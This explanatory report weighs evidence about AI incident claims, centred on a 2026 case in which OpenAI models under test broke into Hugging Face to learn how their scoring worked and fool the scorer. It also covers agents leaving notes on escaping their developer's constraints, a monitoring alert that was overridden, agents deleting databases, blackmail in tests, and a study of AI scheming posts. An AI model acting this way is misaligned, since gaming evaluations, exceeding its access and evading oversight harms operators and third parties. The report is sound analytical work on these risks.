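The likelihood ratio also depends on how many people could have produced the report. Suppose a million people use a coding agent, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of inventing and posting a story about it in a given month. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, so such a story would appear in most months even if the agent never misbehaved. The likelihood ratio for the fact that somebody posted such a story therefore can't exceed 1/0.63, or about 1.6, even though almost every user is honest.

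A viral screenshot justifies hardly any change in belief, but a named company's signed statement about its own loss can justify a large one. For a company that would invent such a report only once in 10,000 months and would publish a true one half the time, the report is 5,000 times as likely if the loss happened as if it didn't.

These figures are guesses, and an audited error rate for similar reports would be a better starting point. But writing the guesses down helps two people who disagree see whether they differ about how common such events are or about how far to trust the source.

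### The Hugging Face incident, as the evidence arrived

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. The public learned this in stages, and how much a careful reader should have believed changed at each stage.

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16. The company reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in, that its logs held more than 17,000 events, and that it had informed law enforcement. It did not know which model had powered the attack.

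Hugging Face's first notice was strong evidence of a break-in. A company gains little by announcing that an intruder has taken its credentials, and lying to law enforcement is risky. The evidence that an AI had run the attack was somewhat weaker, because it depended on how Hugging Face interpreted its own logs. The notice also recommended keeping a capable model on one's own infrastructure, which could benefit Hugging Face because its business is hosting models that people can download. The notice contained no evidence about OpenAI. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach approved of the notice's level of certainty because Hugging Face acknowledged that it was still assessing the effects on customers.

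On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a combination of its models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. This was new evidence, because only OpenAI's records could show what its models had done. It was also an admission that could bring lawsuits and investigations. Hugging Face, which could compare the account with its own logs, accepted it, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, supplied a quote for the announcement. From then on the two companies were working together, so their later statements were no longer fully independent.

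Willison pointed out that the public then had the two companies' statements and a paper from May describing the test. The paper couldn't confirm the break-in, but it did confirm that the test existed before anyone had an incident to explain.

Hugging Face published its postmortem on July 27. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the report quoted commands verbatim and gave times to the minute, from a first action at 02:28 UTC on July 9 to a last one at 14:14 UTC on July 13. Such detail is good evidence because OpenAI, or an outside firm with its own records, could check each item and catch errors. Four people signed the report as writers, and more than 130 others added their names. If the others relied on the same logs, their signatures count for much less than 130 separate reports would.

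*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to that postmortem. A better source of independent support was a third company, Modal Labs, which said that OpenAI's agent had reached its systems too. Hugging Face then clarified that Modal's own infrastructure was never compromised, and that the agent had used an unsecured program belonging to one of Modal's customers. An early account had slightly overstated the incident, but the correction did not change the account of the main event.

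On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI had asked the two groups for the analysis and limited it to events between July 7 and July 13. OpenAI also supplied the data, including about 1,300 transcripts. The groups could therefore check OpenAI's account against its records, but they were less likely to find anything the records left out.

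Even so, METR and Redwood contradicted OpenAI's July explanation that the models were trying to get the answers to the test, concluding that the models could already produce answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. A commissioned report deserves more trust when its findings differ from what the client has already told the public.

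### The publicity-stunt theory

Some commentators suspected in July that the announcement was a publicity stunt, and they had reasons:

- **Tone.** The security expert Marcus Hutchins wrote that if he had committed a computer crime, his statement would have been "written by lawyers, not my marketing team", as quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.
- **Who benefited.** Heather Ceylan, the chief information security officer at the software company Box, found the story "a little too clean", since OpenAI could show off a frightening capability and Hugging Face could promote open collaboration.
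- **Track record.** John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, recalled in The Guardian's *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story* (2026) that OpenAI had declared its GPT-2 language model too risky to release in 2019. Wilkins (2026), in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, added that a $1 billion investment from Microsoft followed.
- **Loosened controls.** The philosopher Luciano Floridi compared OpenAI to someone who loosens the lid of a kitchen blender, turns it to full speed and issues a solemn statement about the soup on the ceiling. Startmag's *Has OpenAI really lost control of its AI?* reported the comparison.

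There had also been a recent false alarm. A senator said a general had told him that Anthropic's latest model could break into almost all of the military's classified systems within hours, and social media users turned this into a claim that an AI had hacked the National Security Agency. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI* corrected the claim. A reader who remembered this had good reason to start with low odds that the next AI hacking story was true.

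Most of these critics objected to how OpenAI told the story and did not deny the break-in. Hutchins thought the real scandal was that OpenAI had tested dangerous models recklessly. The more radical theory is that the companies staged the incident as a "psy-op", an operation meant to manipulate public opinion.

The order of events counts against that theory. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* noted that Hugging Face reported the attack on July 16, and that OpenAI seems to have discovered its own involvement only several days later. If Hugging Face took part in a hoax, it had to invent an attack and report it to law enforcement without naming OpenAI, the company the hoax was supposed to benefit. If it didn't take part, someone really broke into its systems, and the only remaining doubt is whether OpenAI's models were responsible.

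A company's desire for publicity can weaken its claim to have carried out an attack only slightly as evidence, because it makes true claims more likely as well as false ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shy company would admit a real attack 10% of the time and falsely claim one once in 100,000 times. The likelihood ratio of its announcement is 10,000. If a publicity-seeking company would admit a real attack 80% of the time and falsely claim one once in 10,000 times, the ratio is still 8,000, even though false claims are ten times as likely.

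Suppose a skeptic who had read Hugging Face's notice put the odds that an OpenAI test was responsible at 1 to 999, since criminals and governments were more obvious suspects. With the same numbers as before, OpenAI's announcement raises the odds to 8,000 to 999, or about 89%. If Hugging Face's agreement has a ratio of 10, the probability reaches 99%. A harsher skeptic might think OpenAI would make a false claim once in 1,000 times. That person should have put the probability at 44% after reading OpenAI's statement, so doubt was reasonable at that point. Hugging Face's agreement raises it to 89%, and its postmortem, with a ratio of only 5 because OpenAI had helped with it, raises it to about 98%. By the end of July, even a very suspicious reader should have accepted that OpenAI's models had broken in.

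GPT-2 was a real model, and Thickstun complained that its risks seemed overblown and that outsiders without access could learn little. That precedent is a reason to suspect OpenAI of exaggerating, but a much weaker reason to think it would invent an event, especially when another company held the logs.

Later evidence supported the critics on Hutchins' main concern, that OpenAI wasn't watching its models closely enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and that the staff on call decided the test could continue. On July 17, OpenAI was still unaware of its role and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. This is hard to reconcile with a stunt, although nobody outside the companies could have known it in July.

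Platformer argued at the time that people were too quick to dismiss the incident. Its article *A big week for AI denialism* relayed a Reuters report, based on three people familiar with the matter, that an agent had left notes explaining how agents could get free of OpenAI's constraints. Readers couldn't tell whether the three sources had separate knowledge, and Reuters could not link the notes to the attack, so the sensible response in July was to leave open whether the report was true. OpenAI's August summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), later described agents leaving messages for one another, which makes the report more believable.

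On July 16, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords. The advice was worth following even for users who had doubts, because replacing a token took little effort, like checking a backup after a warning about a coding agent.

### Andrew Yang's polluted internet

Two months after the incident, another claim about it went far beyond the evidence. On September 16, Andrew Yang, a former Democratic presidential candidate, told CNBC that the escaped bots had "planted self-replicating code all over the internet", making it unusable for testing models. He attributed this to the head of an AI lab, whom he did not name, according to International Business Times' *Andrew Yang Claims Rogue AI Agents Spread Self-Replicating Code Across the Internet* (2026). Comic Sands' *Andrew Yang Alleges Alarming Reason AI CEOs Actually Agreed To Slowdown* (2026) connected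 the claim to the Hugging Face attack and quoted Yang as saying that the bots had "polluted the internet".

International Business Times made two very different claims in one article. According to the headline, agents were already spreading the code, while the summary beneath described labs worrying about what could happen if agents were allowed to spread it. Either might be closer to what the lab chief said.

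Someone could have exaggerated a real event. OpenAI had disclosed that the models used accounts on four outside services and various public websites, and that in a separate incident its agents had exchanged messages through a public wiki. So agents had left traces on the public internet. But OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack, and Hugging Face had checked the software it distributes and found it clean. Both companies had an interest in reassuring people, and neither had searched the whole internet.

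The missing evidence counts heavily against Yang's claim. Many security companies look for self-replicating code, and code spread "all over the internet" would be on machines they protect. AI companies weren't saying this had happened, either. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei cited the July attack in his September essay calling for a slowdown, and that he described a takeover of the internet by AI agents as a possibility that might be six to twelve months away. If he had known that agents had already spread self-replicating code across the internet, it would have been his best example.

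Suppose the prior odds were 1 to 99, which is generous. A viewer who heard Yang cite an unnamed executive might give the report a likelihood ratio of 5, since people often garble technical conversations. That raises the probability to about 5%. If real code on this scale would have led security companies to publish reports by mid-September 90% of the time, the lack of such reports has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and lowers the probability to about 0.5%.

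Yang had better evidence than his viewers, because he knew who had told him and could judge how well placed that person was. A ratio of 20 would have put his belief at 17% before he considered the silence, and about 2% afterward. That would have justified asking the lab chief a question, such as whether anyone had found a copy of the code, but not telling a television audience that the incident had happened.

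The claim then appeared in more places, including a widely followed cryptocurrency account on X. All of these versions traced back to one interview, which relied on one unnamed person, so the repetition added no evidence.

Bolt (2026) disputed Yang's claim two days after the interview in *Andrew Yang Says AI Has ‘Polluted’ the Internet With Self-Replicating Code*, under a headline that ended "That's Not How It Works." The headline is too strong if it means self-replicating code cannot spread across the internet, because programs known as worms have done so since 1988. In October, Anthropic warned that small AI models could clone themselves onto smart televisions and other devices, according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*. The better objection to Yang's claim was that nobody had produced any of the code.

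### Is a plausible invention evidence?

When people learn that somebody made a story up, they sometimes say it is still informative because it could easily have happened. The colonel who withdrew his story about a drone killing its operator defended it similarly.

A reader's judgment that an accident could easily happen belongs in the prior odds, and raising the odds again because of an invented example counts that judgment twice. The writer could have invented the story whether such accidents are common or rare, so once the reader knows it is invented, its likelihood ratio is 1.

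The error grows when it is repeated. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI agent will cause a certain kind of accident this year. If they read an invented account of one, find it plausible, and treat it as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, their estimate rises to 46%. Three more invented stories, treated the same way, raise it to 63%, then 77%, then 87%, although none of the accidents happened.

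A reader can still learn from an invented story if it points out a weakness they had not considered or prompts an expert to explain how likely such an event is. The reasoning or the expert's knowledge then changes the reader's mind, and would have done so even if the writer had labeled the story as fiction. Anthropic's warning about AI worms is a reasonable basis for thinking that an event like the one Yang claimed is more likely in future, but Yang's claim is not a reason to think the warning is more accurate.

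### Does a debunked story show that the risk is unreal?

By Bayes' rule, a reader who learns that a report was fabricated should return to the belief they held before reading it. Suppose a report with a likelihood ratio of 50 raised the odds of an event from 1:99 to 50:99. If the report turns out to be fabricated, the odds go back to 1:99. They don't fall further, because the reader has lost evidence for the event without gaining any against it. People who catch a false story often overcorrect by dismissing the danger it described.

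The same holds for the general risk. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of self-replicating AI code spreading within two years, and went up to 40% after Yang's interview, should return to 20% on learning that nobody had found any such code. People would misunderstand, exaggerate and invent stories about dangerous AI whether or not AI was dangerous, so a false story is no reason to go down to 5%.

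A lack of confirmed cases where one would expect to find some would be evidence against the risk. If investigators had looked into a hundred reports of AI agents attacking real systems and found every one false, a reader could fairly conclude that such attacks are rare or don't happen. But in September 2026 there were confirmed cases. Besides the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing, as Axios reported. A reader who rejected Yang's claim and concluded that AI agents don't get loose would have made a larger error than one who believed the claim.

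The false story about the National Security Agency also resembled a real event. According to Straight Arrow, the Associated Press had reported in June that Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. The correction applied only to the claim of a break-in, not the discovery of vulnerabilities.

A debunking is evidence about the source's reliability. Viewers who remember the September interview should assign a lower likelihood ratio to the next claim that Yang attributes to an unnamed executive.

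### Is a story that resembles fiction probably false?

The incident did happen, even though accounts of it reminded several people of science fiction. One commenter on Hugging Face's first notice called it "Literally the plot of terminator 2", and another thought it was closer to the third film. Forlini compared the postmortem to a science fiction novel, and Platformer's writer made a similar comparison about what was coming out about OpenAI's models.

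Resemblance to fiction is still weak evidence against a story. People who invent incidents borrow from films, and retellers bend true accounts toward plots they already know. Suppose, also with invented figures, that 60% of false AI incident stories resemble a familiar film and 20% of true ones do. The resemblance then has a ratio of 1/3, which would lower the 34% from the anonymous post to about 14%. It would hardly affect the Hugging Face case by the end of July, when the odds were about 80 to 1. Dividing them by three leaves about 27 to 1, or 96%.

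The real ratio may be closer to 1 than in this example. Science fiction writers think about what machines might do, so some of their plots will resemble real accidents. Language models also learn from text that includes those plots, which is Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail in its tests. If a model imitates a film, a true report of what it did will look like a false one. Someone who set very low prior odds because the idea sounded like a film has already used that information, so applying the ratio as well would count the resemblance twice.

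Sometimes a report resembles fiction because of its wording, not the event it describes. Headline writers described the OpenAI models as going "rogue", which suggests that they rebelled. Experts who spoke to Scientific American accepted that the models had broken into Hugging Face but thought that description misleading. "Was this really running amok? No," Alan Woodward told the magazine. Vishal Misra, a computing professor whom Ortutay interviewed, said that the agents did what they were trained to do and that the security around them was extremely lax. A skeptic who thought the rebellion sounded like a screenplay was right to doubt it, but the break-in could have happened without a rebellion.

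## How incident databases admit and label claims

An entry in an AI incident database shows only that somebody reported an event, so even the largest database, which holds thousands of entries, may not show how often AI agents really delete company records. Databases differ in how much they check a claim before admitting it and in how clearly they mark what remains in doubt.

### From a report to a record

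Atherton and McGregor revised the AI Incident Database's guide in October 2026. Its governing principle is that the database records public allegations of harm or near harm, and its editors do not judge every factual claim. In the guide, a report is a source document, such as a news article or court filing. An incident record is the editors' own short account of an event, with one or more reports attached. Ten articles about one event produce ten reports but only one record, and a later lawsuit or apology is normally added to the same record.

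The false story about the Swedish television season shows how this works. Suppose somebody had submitted Aftonbladet's article on the day it appeared. An editor would save the text without rewriting it, search for an existing record, and ask five questions:

1. Is there a specific event? A finished edit vanished from a server, so yes.
2. Can the editor identify an AI system? The sources mentioned only "an AI agent", which is enough, because the exact model may be unknown.
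3. Did the AI help cause the harm? According to the sources, the agent deleted the files.
4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss? The production company lost months of work.
5. Is there enough evidence? A single source that backs up the main facts will do, provided the editor can express any doubt without speculating. A newspaper citing anonymous sources would probably pass.

The false story would therefore probably have entered the database, under a title saying that an agent "reportedly" deleted the season. Once TV4 announced that a person had deleted it, the guide would have required the editors to revise the record. If they could no longer support the claim about AI, they might have had to reclassify the record or remove it.

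Editors also rank sources to choose a baseline report, which establishes the record. They prefer a primary public document, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing or a company disclosure, then independent reports with clear sourcing, then specialist or local sources with facts that nobody else has. They accept a firsthand social media post only if it is the sole direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. They try to avoid screenshots with no traceable origin, a practice that would exclude many of the fake Google search answers of 2024.

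When sources are equally good, editors choose the earliest one that is free to read. The public can then check the record easily, and editors can add later reports to make up for an early article's mistakes.

Atherton and McGregor normally exclude thought experiments, forecasts, laboratory demonstrations, routine outages, and model errors that stay inside a test. They would exclude an accurate account of the drone that killed its operator as a thought experiment, and the blackmail of a fictional executive as a test. This works only if the submitted source keeps the detail that the event was hypothetical or a test. The tweet that did not mention the simulation described an armed drone attacking people, which sounds like a very serious incident.

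The guide would probably not exclude the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because it left the test and could count as near harm.

### What "reportedly" leaves out

The editors write "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" for accusations and pending lawsuits. They state an event directly if a company admits it or a court or regulator makes a formal finding. If a case settles without an admission, they still call the wrongdoing "alleged".

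Words like "reportedly" show that a claim is not settled, but not how strong the evidence is. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, summarized 109 records that the database added between February and April 2026. The roundup uses "reportedly" both for the claim that the Kiro coding tool was implicated in a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business and for the claim that an agent deleted the PocketOS database. Amazon disputes the first account, while the second has much better support, including the agent's own written apology.

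The guide provides no grade for the evidence behind a finished record and no field for whether a claim is confirmed, disputed or withdrawn. Paeth and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the database's core method does not explicitly address uncertainty. An add-on classification of technical causes addresses it by marking each fact as "known" or "potential", but at the time it covered only 188 of more than 750 incidents.

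The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* adds an assessment of information quality and confidence to the database's records. According to the repository's *Incident View*, a language model produces the tracker's classifications from the same reports. The model can identify a vague report, but it has no outside evidence to show that a detailed report is false.

The guide is also less strict about recording corrections than about making them. Atherton and McGregor want editors to correct errors openly, but notes about later developments are optional. According to *Apps and Summaries*, the AI Incident Database publishes a list of flagged reports that may have issues, but the guide doesn't call for a public list of removed incidents. A reader who returned to find a record gone might never learn why.

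A correction may affect only part of a record. In February 2026, an AI coding agent allegedly published a blog post attacking a maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used charting program. The news site Ars Technica covered the episode, then retracted its article because it had attributed purportedly AI-generated quotations to the maintainer. The database rightly kept its record of the agent's post and created another for the false quotations.

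### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD uses software for most of the work that editors do at the AI Incident Database. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps, which ran as follows in 2025:

- A news service called Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same event. The monitor receives the groups that concern AI, about 1,000 a day.
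- A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to an incident.
- The models then label each article separately, and the most common label wins. If two of three articles look like hazards, the whole event becomes a hazard.
- Another model writes a title and summary from three articles by leading outlets, and compares the event with existing entries to see whether they belong together.

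Nobody checks whether the claim is true at any of these steps, and the OECD says it does not independently verify the articles. The vote also counts copies as separate articles. Three outlets that repeated Aftonbladet's claim would have supplied three votes for "incident", although all relied on the same anonymous sources.

A typical entry is OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning*. According to its summary, the search engine's AI feature falsely reported that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies, after a Reddit group planted fake stories online. The software chose the label "incident" because, according to a separate passage, the false answer spread, including through a news channel, and misinformed the public. Both the summary and this explanation are marked "AI generated", and a notice above them warns readers not to report the information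 as the OECD's official view.

These labels show who wrote the text, but readers still have to judge the evidence. The summary omits how the planted stories misled the system, and the explanation gives the cause as "poisoned training or input data", which covers two different faults. Fake pages in search results stop misleading the system once somebody removes them, but false text in the training data can affect a model's answers until its developer corrects the model. Readers would have to open the articles to find out which fault occurred, or whether anyone knew.

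The software can also drop a qualifier, as people do. In early December 2026, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included an entry about two US Commerce Department officials accused of obstructing investigations into chip smuggling. The title included "allegedly", and the summary noted that the officials denied the accusation. Yet the explanation of the label treated the obstruction as having "already occurred" and classed it as an incident. The story was about chip sales, and no AI system had done anything in it, so Atherton and McGregor's causal question would have excluded it.

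### How one event becomes several

The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for four days after the event first appears, and the OECD warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that articles about one incident often appear months or years apart. If a family blames a chatbot for a death in March, sues in June and settles the following January, the monitor could have three entries for one death.

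Mengesha and colleagues searched for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries in the OECD monitor for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained. The same steps reduced the entries for 2024 from eight to one.

Duplicates also appear within the four days. On December 4, 2026, the monitor listed "AI and Quantum Computing Fears Trigger Bitcoin Market Crash" and "AI-Driven Cryptography Fears Trigger Bitcoin Sell-Off" as separate hazards, although both described the same fall in Bitcoin's price.

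The window may also keep corrections from reaching the entries they concern. The software writes its summary when it adds an event. If the monitor had an entry for the claim that an AI deleted the Swedish season, Priestley's correction probably would not have reached it. The article came five days after the first report, so it would have missed the window, and the classifier might also have judged it unrelated because it described a human error.

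In spring 2026, about 37% of the monitor's entries were hazards rather than incidents (5,312 hazards and 9,218 incidents). Of the 20 newest entries on December 5, 12 were hazards, including a warning about AI from the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, an investor's warning of human extinction, and Tesla's plans for self-driving cars. The full total therefore overstates the number of AI incidents, because it includes speeches and business plans.

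A smaller project, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), relies on people. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes it as a voluntary database that takes submissions from the public, filters them and publishes the results. The word "Controversies" in its name suggests a wider scope than the other two, since an AI system can be controversial without having harmed anyone.

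### What a rising count can mean

By early December 2026 the OECD monitor held about 19,660 entries, 35% more than the 14,530 it had in the spring. In *AI Incidents*, the OECD refers to an "exponential increase" in incidents. Yet according to the monitor's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true, because AI news overall can grow faster than news about AI going wrong.

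Mengesha and colleagues separate three influences on a count, which one can write as a product:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harm per use × share of harms recorded

If use doubled, harm per use fell by a quarter, and the share of harms that a database records rose from 1% to 2%, the number of recorded harms would triple (2 × 0.75 × 2), even though each use had become safer.

Databases record a small and unstable share of AI harms because each harm must pass six stages to be included. Somebody must detect it, recognize that AI was involved, keep a record and tell somebody else. The report must then be picked up for a database and judged within its scope. If half of all harms passed each stage, only about 1.6% (0.5^6) would be recorded. If everyone who detected a harm then recognized AI's part in it, the count would double even though the number of harms had not changed.

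Mengesha and colleagues' chatbot example shows how a count of incidents can mislead. They estimated that Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and about 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the share of bad responses fell from 60% to 33% even as their number rose. Over the same period, matching records in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12.

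These estimates are rough. The researchers applied OpenAI's figures about its own product to every chatbot. Using their model, they assigned only a 59% probability to the conclusion that chatbots had become safer per conversation while exposure grew, and 32% to the possibility that the data were inconclusive.

A count also rises when editors search more intensively. Many of the 109 records that Atherton described came from concentrated searches of news and fact-checking sites in southeastern Europe, and some concerned scam videos from 2023 and 2024. A chart by date added would show these as growth in 2026. A chart by event date avoids that mistake but undercounts the most recent months, because reports take time to arrive.

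A few people can have a large influence on how many incidents a database records. In spring 2026, 123 named contributors accounted for 84% of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database. If several of them took a month off, the number of new records might fall even if AI caused as much harm as before.

### Systems that receive reports directly

Underreporting is better understood in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for workers such as pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the agency. At that rate, better reporting could raise the count by at most about 10% (1 ÷ 0.91), so a larger rise would have to include more collisions. Nobody can draw the same conclusion about AI incidents, because the share recorded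 is unknown.

Workers also know things that journalists don't. Employees of the agency's air traffic division supply 7% of the wildlife reports and add information to another 7% from other sources.

Software security uses a different model, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which gives each reported flaw a standard number so that everyone can refer to the same one. Records found to be invalid stay on the list, marked as rejected, and records can also be tagged "disputed". Outsiders can often test a reported flaw on their own copy of the software, which is much harder with an AI incident.

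Both systems exist mainly to prevent repeat incidents. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine won't voluntarily report their mistakes. Recent AI laws make reporting mandatory instead.

| Law | Who must report | When it applies | What must become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Developers | Since August 2025 | Nothing |
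| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | High-risk rules start on December 2, 2027, or in 2028 for some systems | Nothing |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of frontier models | Since January 2026 | Anonymous yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | From January 2027 | Nothing |

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The article on reporting serious incidents is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it applies to high-risk systems, so it will probably produce few reports before those rules start. The European Commission must also publish guidance by September 2, 2027, on how companies should monitor their systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus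 on AI* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues write that reports will go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them.

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline shrinks to 24 hours when people are in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt. False statements can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). A company's report is therefore stronger evidence than a post on its own blog, where a false account may have few consequences.

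The law covers very few events, however. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. Even if the law had covered the false police tip, the 15-day deadline would not have helped, because it runs from discovery and Anthropic took 72 days to notice.

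Members of the public can report critical safety incidents in California too, through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But nobody can check a particular story against an anonymous yearly total. Someone who reads that an AI agent has escaped from a laboratory still depends on journalists, the company and the victim to verify it.

A proposal summarized in CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* would combine mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports and create an agency to investigate incidents. An agency that could demand logs could settle disputes like the one over Kiro, which database editors can't settle from press reports. The proposal would require new laws, money and technical staff.

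### Marking doubt in the record

The most useful improvement databases could make without waiting for legislators would be a status field on each record, with values such as "single source", "confirmed by the company", "disputed" and "contradicted". Readers could then tell the Kiro record from the PocketOS one at a glance. The CVE program's tags and the "known" and "potential" labels in the add-on classification show that editors can apply such marks.

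Adding a status to every existing record would be manageable. The AI Incident Database had about 1,470 records at the end of April 2026, so at ten minutes each this would take roughly 245 hours. Keeping the statuses current would take longer. A record still marked "single source" two years later might be doubtful, or nobody might have rechecked it, so each status should carry the date of the last check. Editors could record observable things, such as a company's denial of the claim, and still keep to their principle of not judging every fact.

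A count of independent sources would help readers who assume that 20 articles mean 20 confirmations. Each part of a claim should have its own count. On the first day of the Swedish story, the newspaper and TV4 both reported that something had gone wrong, but only the newspaper's anonymous sources blamed AI. The count would be two for the event and one for AI's role, however many websites repeated the claim about AI.

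This change would probably take the most work, because an editor has to trace where each article got its information. The AI Incident Database had about four reports for each incident in 2024, and the OECD monitor adds more than 20 entries a day. Software could find articles that credit the same outlet, but it would not detect when reporters had interviewed the same unnamed employee, so its count of independent sources would be an upper limit.

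A public log of corrections would take the least work. Each entry could list the record, the date, the change and the reason, and removed records could keep their numbers, as rejected CVE records do. Researchers who calculate percentages from downloaded copies could then see which records to drop. The log would keep some false claims visible, but experiments suggest that repeating a false claim while correcting it does little harm and may help. The OECD would also have to rewrite a summary when later articles contradict it, and keep checking for such articles for more than four days. However, a longer window would wrongly merge some separate events that resemble each other.

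### The case for a low bar to entry

A database could instead keep out false stories by requiring more evidence before admitting a report. In an invented example, a database receives 1,000 reports, of which 800 are true. A rule requiring two independent sources admits 60% of the true reports and 20% of the false ones. The false share falls from 20% to about 8%, but the database loses 320 true incidents to keep out 160 false ones. A rule that separated true reports from false ones more accurately would do better.

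A high bar for evidence would exclude some kinds of true incidents more often than others. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people from certain postcodes. No resident can afford a lawsuit and no journalist investigates, so the incident is unlikely to have even one source. A shocking chatbot answer in the United States may lead to a viral post, several articles and a company statement within a day. A high bar would therefore skew the database further toward incidents that English-speaking journalists notice.

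Admitting weak reports also has drawbacks. A false entry can damage a company or a person, and editors spend time on claims that are never confirmed. People who see only the total number of entries will not see their labels. A database that admits weak reports should therefore publish its totals by status, so that people can quote the number of confirmed incidents separately.

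## Checking reports against transcripts, logs and replications

Editors of incident databases mostly read other people's written accounts of events. In 2026, two research teams worked with evidence closer to the events. One collected transcripts of conversations between users and AI systems, shared as links or screenshots. The other rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran AI agents through them to see whether the harm happened again.

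### Searching X for transcripts

In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched X for evidence of AI systems scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that the user or developer does not want. The UK AI Security Institute funded the study. Experiments had already produced such behavior, but critics called the tests artificial, so the researchers looked for cases from ordinary use. They also counted "scheming-related" behavior, which has to meet only half of the definition. An agent can qualify by openly ignoring an instruction or merely by concealing something.

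| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a chat link | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that an inexpensive language model flagged as possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 gave at least 5 points out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

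The score measured how strong and credible the evidence was. A post got 3 if the behavior could easily be an ordinary error, and 4 if it was unusual but other explanations remained plausible. It got 5 if scheming-related behavior was the more likely explanation, even if the evidence was partial, the behavior minor or the account somewhat doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. A threshold of 6 instead of 5 would have reduced the total to 182.

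To test the scoring, two human experts and nine language models rated the same 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so a nine-point gap, the largest possible, counts 81 times as much as a one-point gap. Kappa was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus score.

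This comparison makes the model look slightly better than it should, because the average of two people's scores is less noisy than one person's. The measure also barely changes when one scorer gives a 4 and another gives a 5, even though that difference decides whether most of these incidents count.

The researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behavior, but almost all of the 183,420 flagged posts were irrelevant. If Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly passed one irrelevant post in 500, about 365 of the 895 would be mistakes, and a test on 52 posts is too small to detect an error rate that low. Having people reread a random sample of the 895 would be a better check.

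Merging the duplicates worked well for the most popular stories. The story of an agent that deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta appeared in 112 posts and counts as one incident. But five posts about the coding company Replit count as five incidents, although two describe the same deleted database, two describe the same wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several companies' accidents. The database deletion happened in July 2025, three months before the study period began. Errors like these change the total only slightly.

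### How a transcript can mislead

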